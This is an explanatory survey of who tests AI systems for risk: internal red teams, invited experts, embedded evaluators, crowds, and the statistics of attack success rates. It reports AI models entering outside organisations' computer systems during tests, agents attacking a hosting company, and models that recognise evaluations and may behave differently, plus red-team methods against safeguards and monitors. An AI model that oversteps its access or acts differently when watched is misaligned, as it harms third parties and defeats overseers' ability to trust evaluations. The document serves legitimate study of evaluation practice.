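# External and crowdsourced evaluators in the assessment of AI risks

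## Who tests AI systems for risk, and what they do

AI developers test their systems for dangerous or harmful behaviour before release, and several ask outsiders to do part of the work. These range from half a dozen specialists with desks in the developer's office to thousands of volunteers at a public event. Some test whether a model will help with weapons or computer break-ins, while others check whether it insults an ethnic group or shows signs of deceiving the people who oversee it. Researchers, companies and regulators disagree about who does this best. The question became more pressing in autumn 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the largest developers, each announced that outside evaluators would work inside the company.

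### One test from start to finish

In early 2022 OpenAI asked outside experts to test DALL-E 2, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. Part of their job was to get past the program's defences against sexually explicit images. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports that the experts found a category of requests that the defences missed, and that OpenAI strengthened the defences before it released the system.

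OpenAI's staff begin by choosing which risks to investigate, who will investigate them and which version of the system to test. An early version without safeguards shows what the model is capable of, while a nearly finished one is closer to what users will encounter. Each expert then gets instructions, which may describe the system, its known safeguards and the most important risks, or may leave the expert free to explore. The expert types a request, reads the answer, changes the request and tries again. When the system does something harmful, the expert writes a flaw report, a structured account of the fault for those who can fix it. The report usually contains the request and the answer, the kind of harm, a risk level on a fixed scale and the reason for that level.

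Company staff then decide whether the example breaks an existing policy or calls for a new one. Examples that are good enough become automatic tests for later versions of the model, according to OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). Some examples need a new policy because they fit no known category of harm. People who tested the speech functions of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, found, for instance, that it sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice.

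### Provoking and judging

The DALL-E experts did two jobs, red teaming and rating. Red teaming means trying to make an AI system behave harmfully in order to find its flaws. The term comes from American war games during the Cold War and reached AI through computer security. Rating means judging whether an output is harmful, and the rater need not have provoked it. "Evaluator" covers both red teamers and raters. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the British online safety regulator Ofcom, puts the two jobs in separate stages, first writing and entering the attacks, then analysing the outputs.

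The same people often both attack a system and rate its answers. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes an early Anthropic project in which several hundred crowd workers did both with a chatbot. Anthropic has also used crowd workers only to compare two answers and pick the better one. Specialists' work sometimes falls between attacking and rating. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a panel of specialists who tried out biology scenarios on a model trained to answer any request. They scored how much the model's guidance would help a novice compared with an expert. OpenAI does not call this red teaming, because there was no safeguard to break.

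A red teamer who fails ninety-nine times and succeeds once has found a real flaw and lost only time, but a rater who is right once in a hundred times is useless. A large and uneven pool of people could therefore be good at finding flaws and poor at judging them. The two jobs can also require different knowledge. Someone with no training in biology may get laboratory instructions out of a model without knowing whether they would work, and OpenAI expects judging to require more knowledge as models improve. Ofcom warns that reviewers with little experience may miss or misjudge harmful content. More training may not settle disagreements about stereotypes or hate speech, because people dispute what counts as harm. So if volunteers in a competition find hundreds of flaws, that is weak evidence that volunteers make good raters. Disagreement among raters is also weak evidence about who finds the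 most flaws.

### The kinds of evaluator

An internal red team consists of the developer's own employees, who can work at stages when trade secrets or legal limits keep outsiders away. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research warn that these employees may be unable to refuse an assignment, and that non-disclosure agreements may stop them from raising concerns in public. They add that employees may overlook harms to people unlike themselves, as the staff of social media companies did when they first moderated content.

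Invited experts are outside specialists whom a developer selects and gives access to its system for a limited test. OpenAI recruited more than 50 of them before it released GPT-4 in 2023, mainly from cybersecurity and from "trust and safety", the policing of online platforms. Organisations also test models on similar terms. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI supplied the final model and its raw chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release.

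An embedded evaluator belongs to an outside organisation but works inside the developer, with access close to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced such an arrangement with METR in October. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It is doubtful that all four fit the definition. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. One critic in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) complained that no assessor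 could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Crowd workers earn money per task or per hour through an online labour platform. An open crowd is a large pool that members of the public may join, usually through a competition or a public exercise. For example, more than 2,000 volunteers tested language models at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Crowds tend to get less time and less access than specialists. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) compared six exercises and found that crowds had limited time and could reach the model only through an API, a connection for sending requests and receiving answers. Experts faced fewer limits on time and computing power, and sometimes got versions of the model without safeguards. Some developers also use language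 models to attack other models, but the classifiers that score these attacks recognise only the kinds of offence in their training data.

An affected group is the people who would suffer a particular harm. Its members can belong to any of the other pools, since an employee, an invited expert or a volunteer may also be a target of the abuse being tested. They can also inform a test without taking part in it. In a hypothetical example from Ofcom, a social media platform is adding a chatbot that children will probably use. Before testing it for pornographic output, the platform asks civil society groups how children come across such material online, and bases its tests on the answers. A pool's demographic coverage is the extent to which it includes the populations that use a system or suffer its harms.

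Terms differ between these kinds of evaluator, and within each kind from one contract to the next:

| Evaluator | Typical number | Access | Selection | Payer | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | A dedicated team, sometimes with other staff | Widest, from early versions on | Developer hires them | Developer, through salaries | Little; non-disclosure agreements may apply |
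| Invited expert | From one small team to several dozen people | Chosen versions, usually through an API | Developer | Developer offers fees or credits; some decline | At OpenAI, only after review and approval |
| Embedded evaluator | About six per organisation | Internal models and records, within an agreed scope | Outside organisation; OpenAI approves Transluce's staff | METR and Transluce take no fee; the developer supplies computing | Own report, subject to redactions |
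| Crowd worker | Several hundred | API, for a limited time | Client, through a labour platform | Client, per task or hour | Client decides what to release |
| Open crowd | Up to thousands | API, for a limited time | Participants come forward themselves | Often nobody; some contests offer prizes | Depends on the organiser's rules |
| Member of an affected group | Varies | As for the pool they join | By their relation to the harm | As for the pool they join | As for the pool they join |

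### "External" and "crowdsourced"

"External" describes whom an evaluator works for, while "crowdsourced" describes how an organiser gathers a large number of people. A developer can hire several hundred crowd workers who are not its employees and still control the whole test by writing their instructions, setting their pay and keeping the results. The team in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is much smaller, with six members who will spend four months inside OpenAI.

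External evaluators can still depend on the company they assess. Financial ties are the easiest to check, and Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, although companies supply access and tokens, the units in which they meter use of a model. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, regardless of their findings. Transluce has declined payment, but OpenAI still approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for further access.

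Even a single evaluator can have more control over publication in one assessment than in another. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could not veto the findings, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to say so, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where they have to take the conclusions on trust. Transluce has a similar right at OpenAI, but it also may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

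### Attack success rate

Many red-teaming exercises summarize their results in a single number, the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the system break its rules. If 30 of 100 attempts succeed, the rate is 0.3. A developer that repeats the same test with the same judge after a repair can use the rate to see whether the repair worked. Comparing rates from different exercises is much harder. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens the attack success rate to the survival rate in a medical trial. Two-year survival on one drug can't be meaningfully compared with three-year survival on another, and published attack success rates often have the same kind of mismatch.

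The usual culprit is the number of tries. Suppose that each try at a task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

With *p* at 0.01, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 0.98, so a system that resists 99 times in 100 appears to fail almost always. The figure of 392 comes from a comparison by Huang and colleagues, who reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack method and 0.31 for an older one. For their method, they drew 392 responses per task and judged only the most promising one, while the older method got a single response.

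Chouldechova and colleagues also reran 160 test requests that Chu and colleagues had written. Chu's team had collected one response to each request and reported a success rate of 0.31 for Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. Chouldechova's team collected 50 responses to each and counted a request as successful if at least one response succeeded. The rate was 0.83, even without any attack added to the requests. The rerun also used a different judge and a setting that made the model's answers more random, so the extra tries may not explain the whole gap.

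Two systems that fail equally often on a single try can differ greatly over repeated tries. For example, one system might always fail on a fifth of the tasks and never on the rest, while another fails one time in five on every task. Both have a failure rate of 0.2 on a single try. After 50 tries per task, the share of tasks with at least one failure is still 0.2 for the first system but almost 1 for the second.

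The choice of tasks can also distort the success rate. Chu's team reported success rates above 0.80 against two OpenAI models for requests about political activities, which OpenAI's policy restricted. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and judged that answering one would clearly break the policy, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. When testers choose their own tasks, their incentives also affect the rate. Feffer and colleagues found that red teamers with little time repeatedly chose the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. Their success rate partly reflects what they chose to attempt, so a specialist who spends a month on one difficult goal will look worse by comparison.

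Then there is the judge, human or automatic, who decides what counts as a success. If α is the true rate, the rate that the judge reports will on average be

(share of real failures caught) × α + (share of safe answers wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both actually fail half the time, and a judge who is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe answers, which gives a reported failure rate of 46%. For the second system, the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 30% of safe answers, which gives a reported rate of 60%. The second system looks more dangerous only because the judge makes different mistakes about it.

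For these reasons, if a public competition has a higher success rate than an expert test of another system, that does not show that crowds are better red teamers. To compare the two, an organiser would have to give both groups the same system, tasks, number of tries and judge. Even then, the rate would not measure the variety or severity of the flaws found, since a thousand repetitions of one trivial flaw would count as a thousand successes. Chouldechova and colleagues add that much red teaming was never meant as measurement. It can serve as an "existence proof", for which one well-documented failure is enough.

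### What the positions disagree about

People who favour small expert teams, open crowds or affected groups disagree on four questions. The first is whether a thousand people find flaws that ten would miss, or mostly find the same ones. The second is whether the pool includes the people who use a system or suffer its harms, since even a very large pool can leave most of them out. The third is how reliable the evaluators are, which covers both how careful their work is and how often they agree. Researchers commonly measure agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a score that corrects for agreement by chance. The fourth is whether an evaluator's background changes the verdict. If careful people with different lives judge the same output differently, more training and better instructions will not remove the difference, and whoever picks the raters has partly decided what counts as a flaw.

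## The case for small expert teams with inside access

Some flaws can't be found by testing a finished product, no matter how many people test it. People using a released chatbot can't question an earlier version of it, read the records of what it did on the company's own computers, or find out whether anyone was monitoring it. Advocates of small expert teams argue that access and skill determine what an evaluator can find at all, and that a developer can safely give deep access to only a few people. They can hold this view while accepting that a crowd will try more things.

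### What access and skill add

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for such cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling records for METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

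Users of the released models had no way to discover these incidents. Anthropic's own staff, not METR, found the fourth one, and they found it because an outsider was about to read the files. Some of the benefit of an inspection may therefore come before it starts. Outside specialists can also contribute to such incidents, since a single evaluation partner had built all four of the tests that went wrong.

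Small teams can also test versions of a model that a developer could not responsibly release to the public. Cybersecurity tests, for example, normally run without the released model's safeguards.

The results of such tests can be dangerous. OpenAI warns that a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards could help criminals if it became known too early, and it relies on strict access rules and controlled disclosure to prevent that. Outside assessors can also be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified fields, where companies may lack the data or expertise, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Vetting a dozen people for this work is practical, but vetting a few thousand volunteers hardly is. Even a small organisation can become a target, though. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models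 and later probed METR's systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive.

Finally, someone has to judge the answers, and untrained raters may not know whether a set of laboratory instructions would work. Adding more raters does not help much if they all lack the same knowledge, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

### Internal red teams

A developer's own employees have the most access and know the system best. Apollo Research, whose business is outside evaluation, concedes that developers have far more context on their own training runs than any third party could gain.

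The best-known account of such work is *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), in which Microsoft's internal red team describes what it learned from testing more than 100 of the company's products. The team advises testers to consider what a system can do and where people will use it before choosing attacks. Some of the faults it found lay outside the language model, such as an outdated software component in a video-processing product, a kind of fault that security specialists already knew how to look for. The team uses automated tools to test more widely, but it found language models unreliable as judges of answers about medicine, cybersecurity or weapons, and it uses human specialists for those. It also says that it needs people who know other languages and cultures, which supports the argument for broader pools, since technical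 skill alone did not equip the team to recognise every harm.

The team wrote this account itself and did not compare its results with anyone else's. The account therefore shows that insiders find many kinds of serious flaws, but not that outsiders would have missed them.

The obvious objection to internal teams is that the developer is judging its own product. A case from 2026 gives this objection some support. In February, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its models could automate AI research with catastrophic results. METR (2026) reviewed the report using non-public material and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic's employees had better information than METR but overestimated the strength of their argument. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

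Defenders of internal teams can reply that the episode ended as it should have, with an outside reader catching the problem. The Frontier Model Forum takes this view, saying that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but cannot replace it. The internal team would find and fix flaws throughout development, and outsiders would check the company's conclusions. This reply works only if outsiders see enough information to check those conclusions.

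### Invited experts

OpenAI has invited outsiders to test each of its major models since GPT-4. It admitted that GPT-4's testers came mostly from Western, English-speaking professional circles. For GPT-4o in 2024, it worked with a broader group of more than 100 red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. From early March to late June, they tested successive snapshots of the model as its training and safeguards progressed. They used an internal tool for the first three phases and the iPhone app that customers would get for the last. Testers still had to be invited, but OpenAI was clearly recruiting for breadth as well as technical skill.

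Tests of later models focused more on severe risks. For the o1 models, OpenAI asked red teamers to look at requests for help planning real attacks, at the natural sciences and at the models' ability to do AI research. In a survey answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions and final release candidates of o3 to the American and British AI safety institutes and to private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The outside tests of GPT-5 covered long stretches of autonomous work, deception, offensive cybersecurity and whether the model's laboratory plans would work in practice. OpenAI says it lets outside organisations use their own methods in this kind of work.

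Invited experts do not depend on the developer for their careers, and a company can call on a virologist for a month without hiring one. But these experts usually have little time. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that even well-established evaluators such as Apollo Research and METR lack the time and access for rigorous tests.

Access has become more important because some models can tell when they are being tested, which Apollo Research (2026) calls "evaluation awareness". A model that is capable of deception and recognises a test could behave well for the evaluator and differently for everyone else. An outsider who sees only the model's answers can't tell whether this is happening. Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have deeper access to the model, including its internal workings. Adding more testers who see only the answers would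 not solve this problem, because the model could deceive each of them in the same way.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Apollo Research argued that tests of a model's final version come too late. Its main example was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Apollo Research, the behaviour behind the attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it.

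The argument has three parts. First, a company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do serious harm during that time, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, much of the risk depends on the company rather than the model, including whether its monitoring covers every place the model runs and how staff respond to alarms. Evaluators cannot learn these things by prompting the model. Third, a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness and makes a good result on a final test hard to trust.

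OpenAI's practice of sharing early versions of its models meets only some of this need. Outsiders can use a snapshot from March to test the model as it was then, but they cannot learn from it how the company was using the model or what its monitors recorded. For that, evaluators need records and conversations with staff while the work is going on.

Public accountability is another argument for inside access. Anthropic says that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of its computing power, is commercially sensitive. An outside organisation can read this material and publish a conclusion. The public then has to trust that organisation instead of the company, which is an improvement only if the organisation is competent and free to disagree with the company.

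Anthropic and OpenAI made the following arrangements in October and November 2026:

| Evaluator and host | What the evaluator examines | What the host may do to the published report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, safety practices and risk management | Require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Request redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
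| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Request redaction of non-public information; bar results on models that only staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Redact confidential information |

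Anthropic's redaction categories include customer data, communications with lawyers and the architecture of its models, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. In September, it had published seven principles for outside assessments, one of which was that the company should get time to fix a problem before the assessor makes it public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Computer security has a similar custom for the same reason, which is that attackers can use an unrepaired flaw. A delay makes more sense for a flaw that engineers can repair than for a finding that the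 company's safety argument is weak, where it mostly protects the company.

Another rule at OpenAI limits what evaluators may publish from conversations with employees. According to Apollo Research, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluator may publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluator can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

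Goodfire is the least like an outside check. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### What evaluators have found from inside

METR had tried shorter inside exercises before these agreements. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research. Both exercises found previously unknown vulnerabilities, which is strong evidence that a tiny team with the right access can be productive. With only one or two testers, however, the exercises can't show how much a larger team with the same access would have added.

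METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about risk, with different levels of access. On 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers did not use that arrangement. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of its August report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

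Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low, as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

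The reviewers learned something important just by reading the unpublished version of a document. They did not have to work on site to do this, so the review is stronger evidence for giving reviewers access to records than for embedding them.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review from November, drew on much more information. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

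Neither review overturned the company's main conclusion, but they changed the reason for believing it and the margin of safety. Those changes matter a good deal when the next model is more capable. If the risk is low mainly because models are weak, it will not stay low for long without better safeguards.

### How close the access comes to an employee's

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Several researchers told NPR in November that the company had not provided it. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. Apollo Research can speak to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argued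 that interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Even if both statements are true, they don't answer the objection. Evaluators most need to hear from employees who are worried about safety, and under these terms those employees can't raise their worries in private. Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues.

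Mowshowitz, who welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose its assessors well, reaches the same verdict on the promise. There is some reason to treat the programme as a first step, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit anyone. Transluce will report which requests for further access OpenAI approved and which it declined, so outsiders can see how the arrangement develops. Transluce also expects broader access for a second assessment in early 2027.

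### Who funds and employs the evaluators

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter in September that set out what embedded evaluators need if the public is to believe them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings.
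2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is limited in time and protects only critical interests, such as security and privacy.
4. Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators have funding that will survive such conclusions.
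5. Evaluators get the access of highly privileged employees, including frank one-to-one conversations with staff.

The fourth condition protects only evaluators whom a company has given access. The letter does not address the legal risks that researchers face when they test a model uninvited.

OpenAI's arrangements do not meet the fifth condition, and the ban on publishing results about internal-only models is hard to reconcile with the third. The conditions themselves have also drawn criticism. In a November blog post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argued that the evaluators are much closer to the industry than the word "independent" implies. Bak-Coleman traced the money and staff of the twelve research organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum and repeatedly found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that support organisations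 evaluating those companies. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. People also move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of one organisation, Guidelight, had worked for OpenAI, for a university centre with effective altruist funding and for a philanthropic fund.

Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. The comparison is fair as far as public trust goes, and Bak-Coleman uses METR's own test to criticize METR. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a conflict of interest would trust the assessment materially less.

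The Forum's first condition answers part of this by ruling out ownership, side business and payment for results, which are the most direct ways to buy a verdict. It does not rule out a donor who also holds shares in an AI company, or an evaluator who hopes to work for one, but disclosure would at least let readers judge such cases. It is also hard to see who else could do the work at present, because few people understand these models without having worked in or near the companies that build them.

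Bak-Coleman does not show that any assessment was biased, and says the point is about structure, not individual motives. METR's October review is some evidence against a cosy relationship, since it sharply criticised Anthropic's methods while Anthropic still had the power to block it. A few tough reports can't settle the matter, because a shared outlook would affect which questions evaluators ask as well as how they answer them. Evaluators who all worry about AI escaping human control may look hard for that risk and barely check for others.

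### Access, evidence and ordinary harms

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states another objection in its title. Six people with company laptops may form impressions that nobody else can check. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

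Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take specific safety claims by the developer and try to verify or falsify them. At OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine four such claims, including that no model has tried to subvert its developers' control during internal use. That claim is definite enough to be found false. Apollo Research has the right to explain publicly which conditions limited its work, though redactions may still prevent others from repeating the test. It also warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack resources or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

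The most serious objection for a general theory of who should test AI concerns which harms get assessed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

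Supporters of embedding can point to the Forum's second condition, which calls for several organisations covering a range of risks. The letter also describes embedded evaluation as a complement to broader outside access. One of its signatories, Miranda Bogen, also co-wrote the Center's warning, so the two positions are compatible. For now, though, the objection stands in practice, because all four of OpenAI's first assessors work on alignment and safeguards. None of them is assigned to examine whether a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in dialect, or how it treats a teenager in distress. A team with full access to training records could miss such harms because nobody on it would think to look for them.

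### Audit laws and the demand for auditors

Voluntary arrangements depend on the company's continued goodwill, and legislators have begun to impose legal requirements instead. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. Illinois is the first American state to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

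A rule like this creates work for professional auditors. An annual audit needs an organisation that can read confidential files, sign its conclusions and return the next year. A crowd of volunteers can do none of these things, although an auditor could use a crowd's results as evidence.

Large firms are already preparing for the market. In September Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. METR, by comparison, had raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Accenture's main business is helping companies and governments use AI. Under the Forum's first condition, Accenture would count as independent of Anthropic only if the two did no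 other significant business together.

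## The case for large open crowds

People who favour open crowds are more worried about harms that nobody has listed than about those a company has listed, which an auditor can check it is dealing with well. A developer's staff test for the misuse and mistakes they can foresee, but people will use a popular product in situations its staff have never been in. Supporters of public testing therefore want a large, mixed group to try the system and see what goes wrong.

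### What supporters expect from a crowd

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) argue for public exercises, which they have organised themselves. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that has helped to run most of the American and Asian events. They say that in-house red teams are often too homogeneous and favour the developer's categories of harm over those that users might describe. Published lists of AI risks don't solve this, because most are too general to help a tester decide what would count as harmful in a particular setting.

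Kennedy and colleagues also point to a shortage of testers. Most people who can run expert tests on a large scale work for AI companies. A firm that builds a product on another company's model may be unable to test it, or may trust that the model is safe. Public bodies have rarely tested AI systems. Kennedy and colleagues want public bodies and volunteers to fill this gap together, which would also help small firms that can't run such tests alone.

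The organisers of the 2023 exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference made a more political argument. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints the summary of their report. They too object to companies judging their own products, though they accept that security and trade secrets sometimes require it. They think democratic oversight should start from the needs of the people a technology will be used on, and that governments and civil society could use evidence from public tests to write rules.

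Finally, the organisers say that data on this scale help analysts tell a systematic fault from a rare one. This is the only argument that depends on the crowd being large. A small group with the right mix of backgrounds might provide the variety that the other arguments depend on just as well.

### Three exercises in the United States

In August 2023, AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence held a public contest at the DEF CON conference. Visitors tested language models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Mislove (2023), writing for the White House science office in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public event of its kind. The public broadcaster KQED described one participant, a community-college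 student who had come to the conference just for the contest.

*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes for a set of 21 tasks and that the winners received a graphics card. The subjects ranged from cybersecurity to misinformation and human rights. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held more than 17,000 conversations with the models.

People talk to a chatbot more conversationally than they search the web, and they mention their preferences and personal circumstances. The organisers found that this can lead a chatbot to tell someone with no bad intentions what they want to hear instead of giving an accurate answer. A security specialist looking for deliberate abuse might not think to test for that.

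The exercise could show how language models in general behaved in 2023, but the public could not use it to judge which companies had done their safety work well. The data do not identify whose model gave which answer. The eight systems also differed, since some companies supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied models with extra layers of protection.

The organisers of a later DEF CON challenge set a harder goal. According to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, they asked participants to find major flaws in a model, not just single failures of its safeguards.

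In September and October 2024, Humane Intelligence let any United States resident aged 18 or over join an evaluation online. It worked with NIST, the American government's standards institute, which was piloting its programme for Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). The organisers especially invited applications from a range of professions, including lawyers, ethicists and policymakers as well as engineers, and 457 people enrolled.

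NIST had defined three scenarios, in which participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or nonsensical plans, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. They tested three language models and aimed for as many violations as possible. The best scorers could go on to a second exercise.

That exercise took place in late October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. The organisers picked the red teamers from ARIA's 30 highest scorers and divided them into two teams. Four owners of AI systems had applied to have their models or applications tested, in scenarios based on office software. The red teamers tried to provoke six categories of harm from a standard list of AI risks, and then judged how useful the list had been. Letting testers criticise the list goes some way towards giving outsiders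 a say in what counts as a risk. But the crowd was no longer open by this stage, since the organisers had in effect used the ARIA round to select a small group.

Kennedy and colleagues conclude that such exercises produce meaningful results. They do not report how many flaws participants found at either event, so their paper is better evidence that a public body can recruit volunteers than that those volunteers find many flaws.

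### Singapore's nine-country challenge

The best evidence that outsiders raise harms a developer might not have listed comes from Singapore. The government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran a test for cultural bias in November and December 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) reports that partner institutes in nine Asian countries helped choose 54 specialists in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies.

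Before anyone tested a model, the specialists met in two online workshops. The organisers started the discussion from a test of bias designed for English speakers in the United States. They asked each specialist for at least ten examples of bias and then had the group vote on the categories of greatest concern in their own countries. The Indian participants added caste, which the American test does not cover. Vietnamese society gives older people more respect, and the Vietnamese participants described a bias against young people that a test limited to prejudice against the old would have missed.

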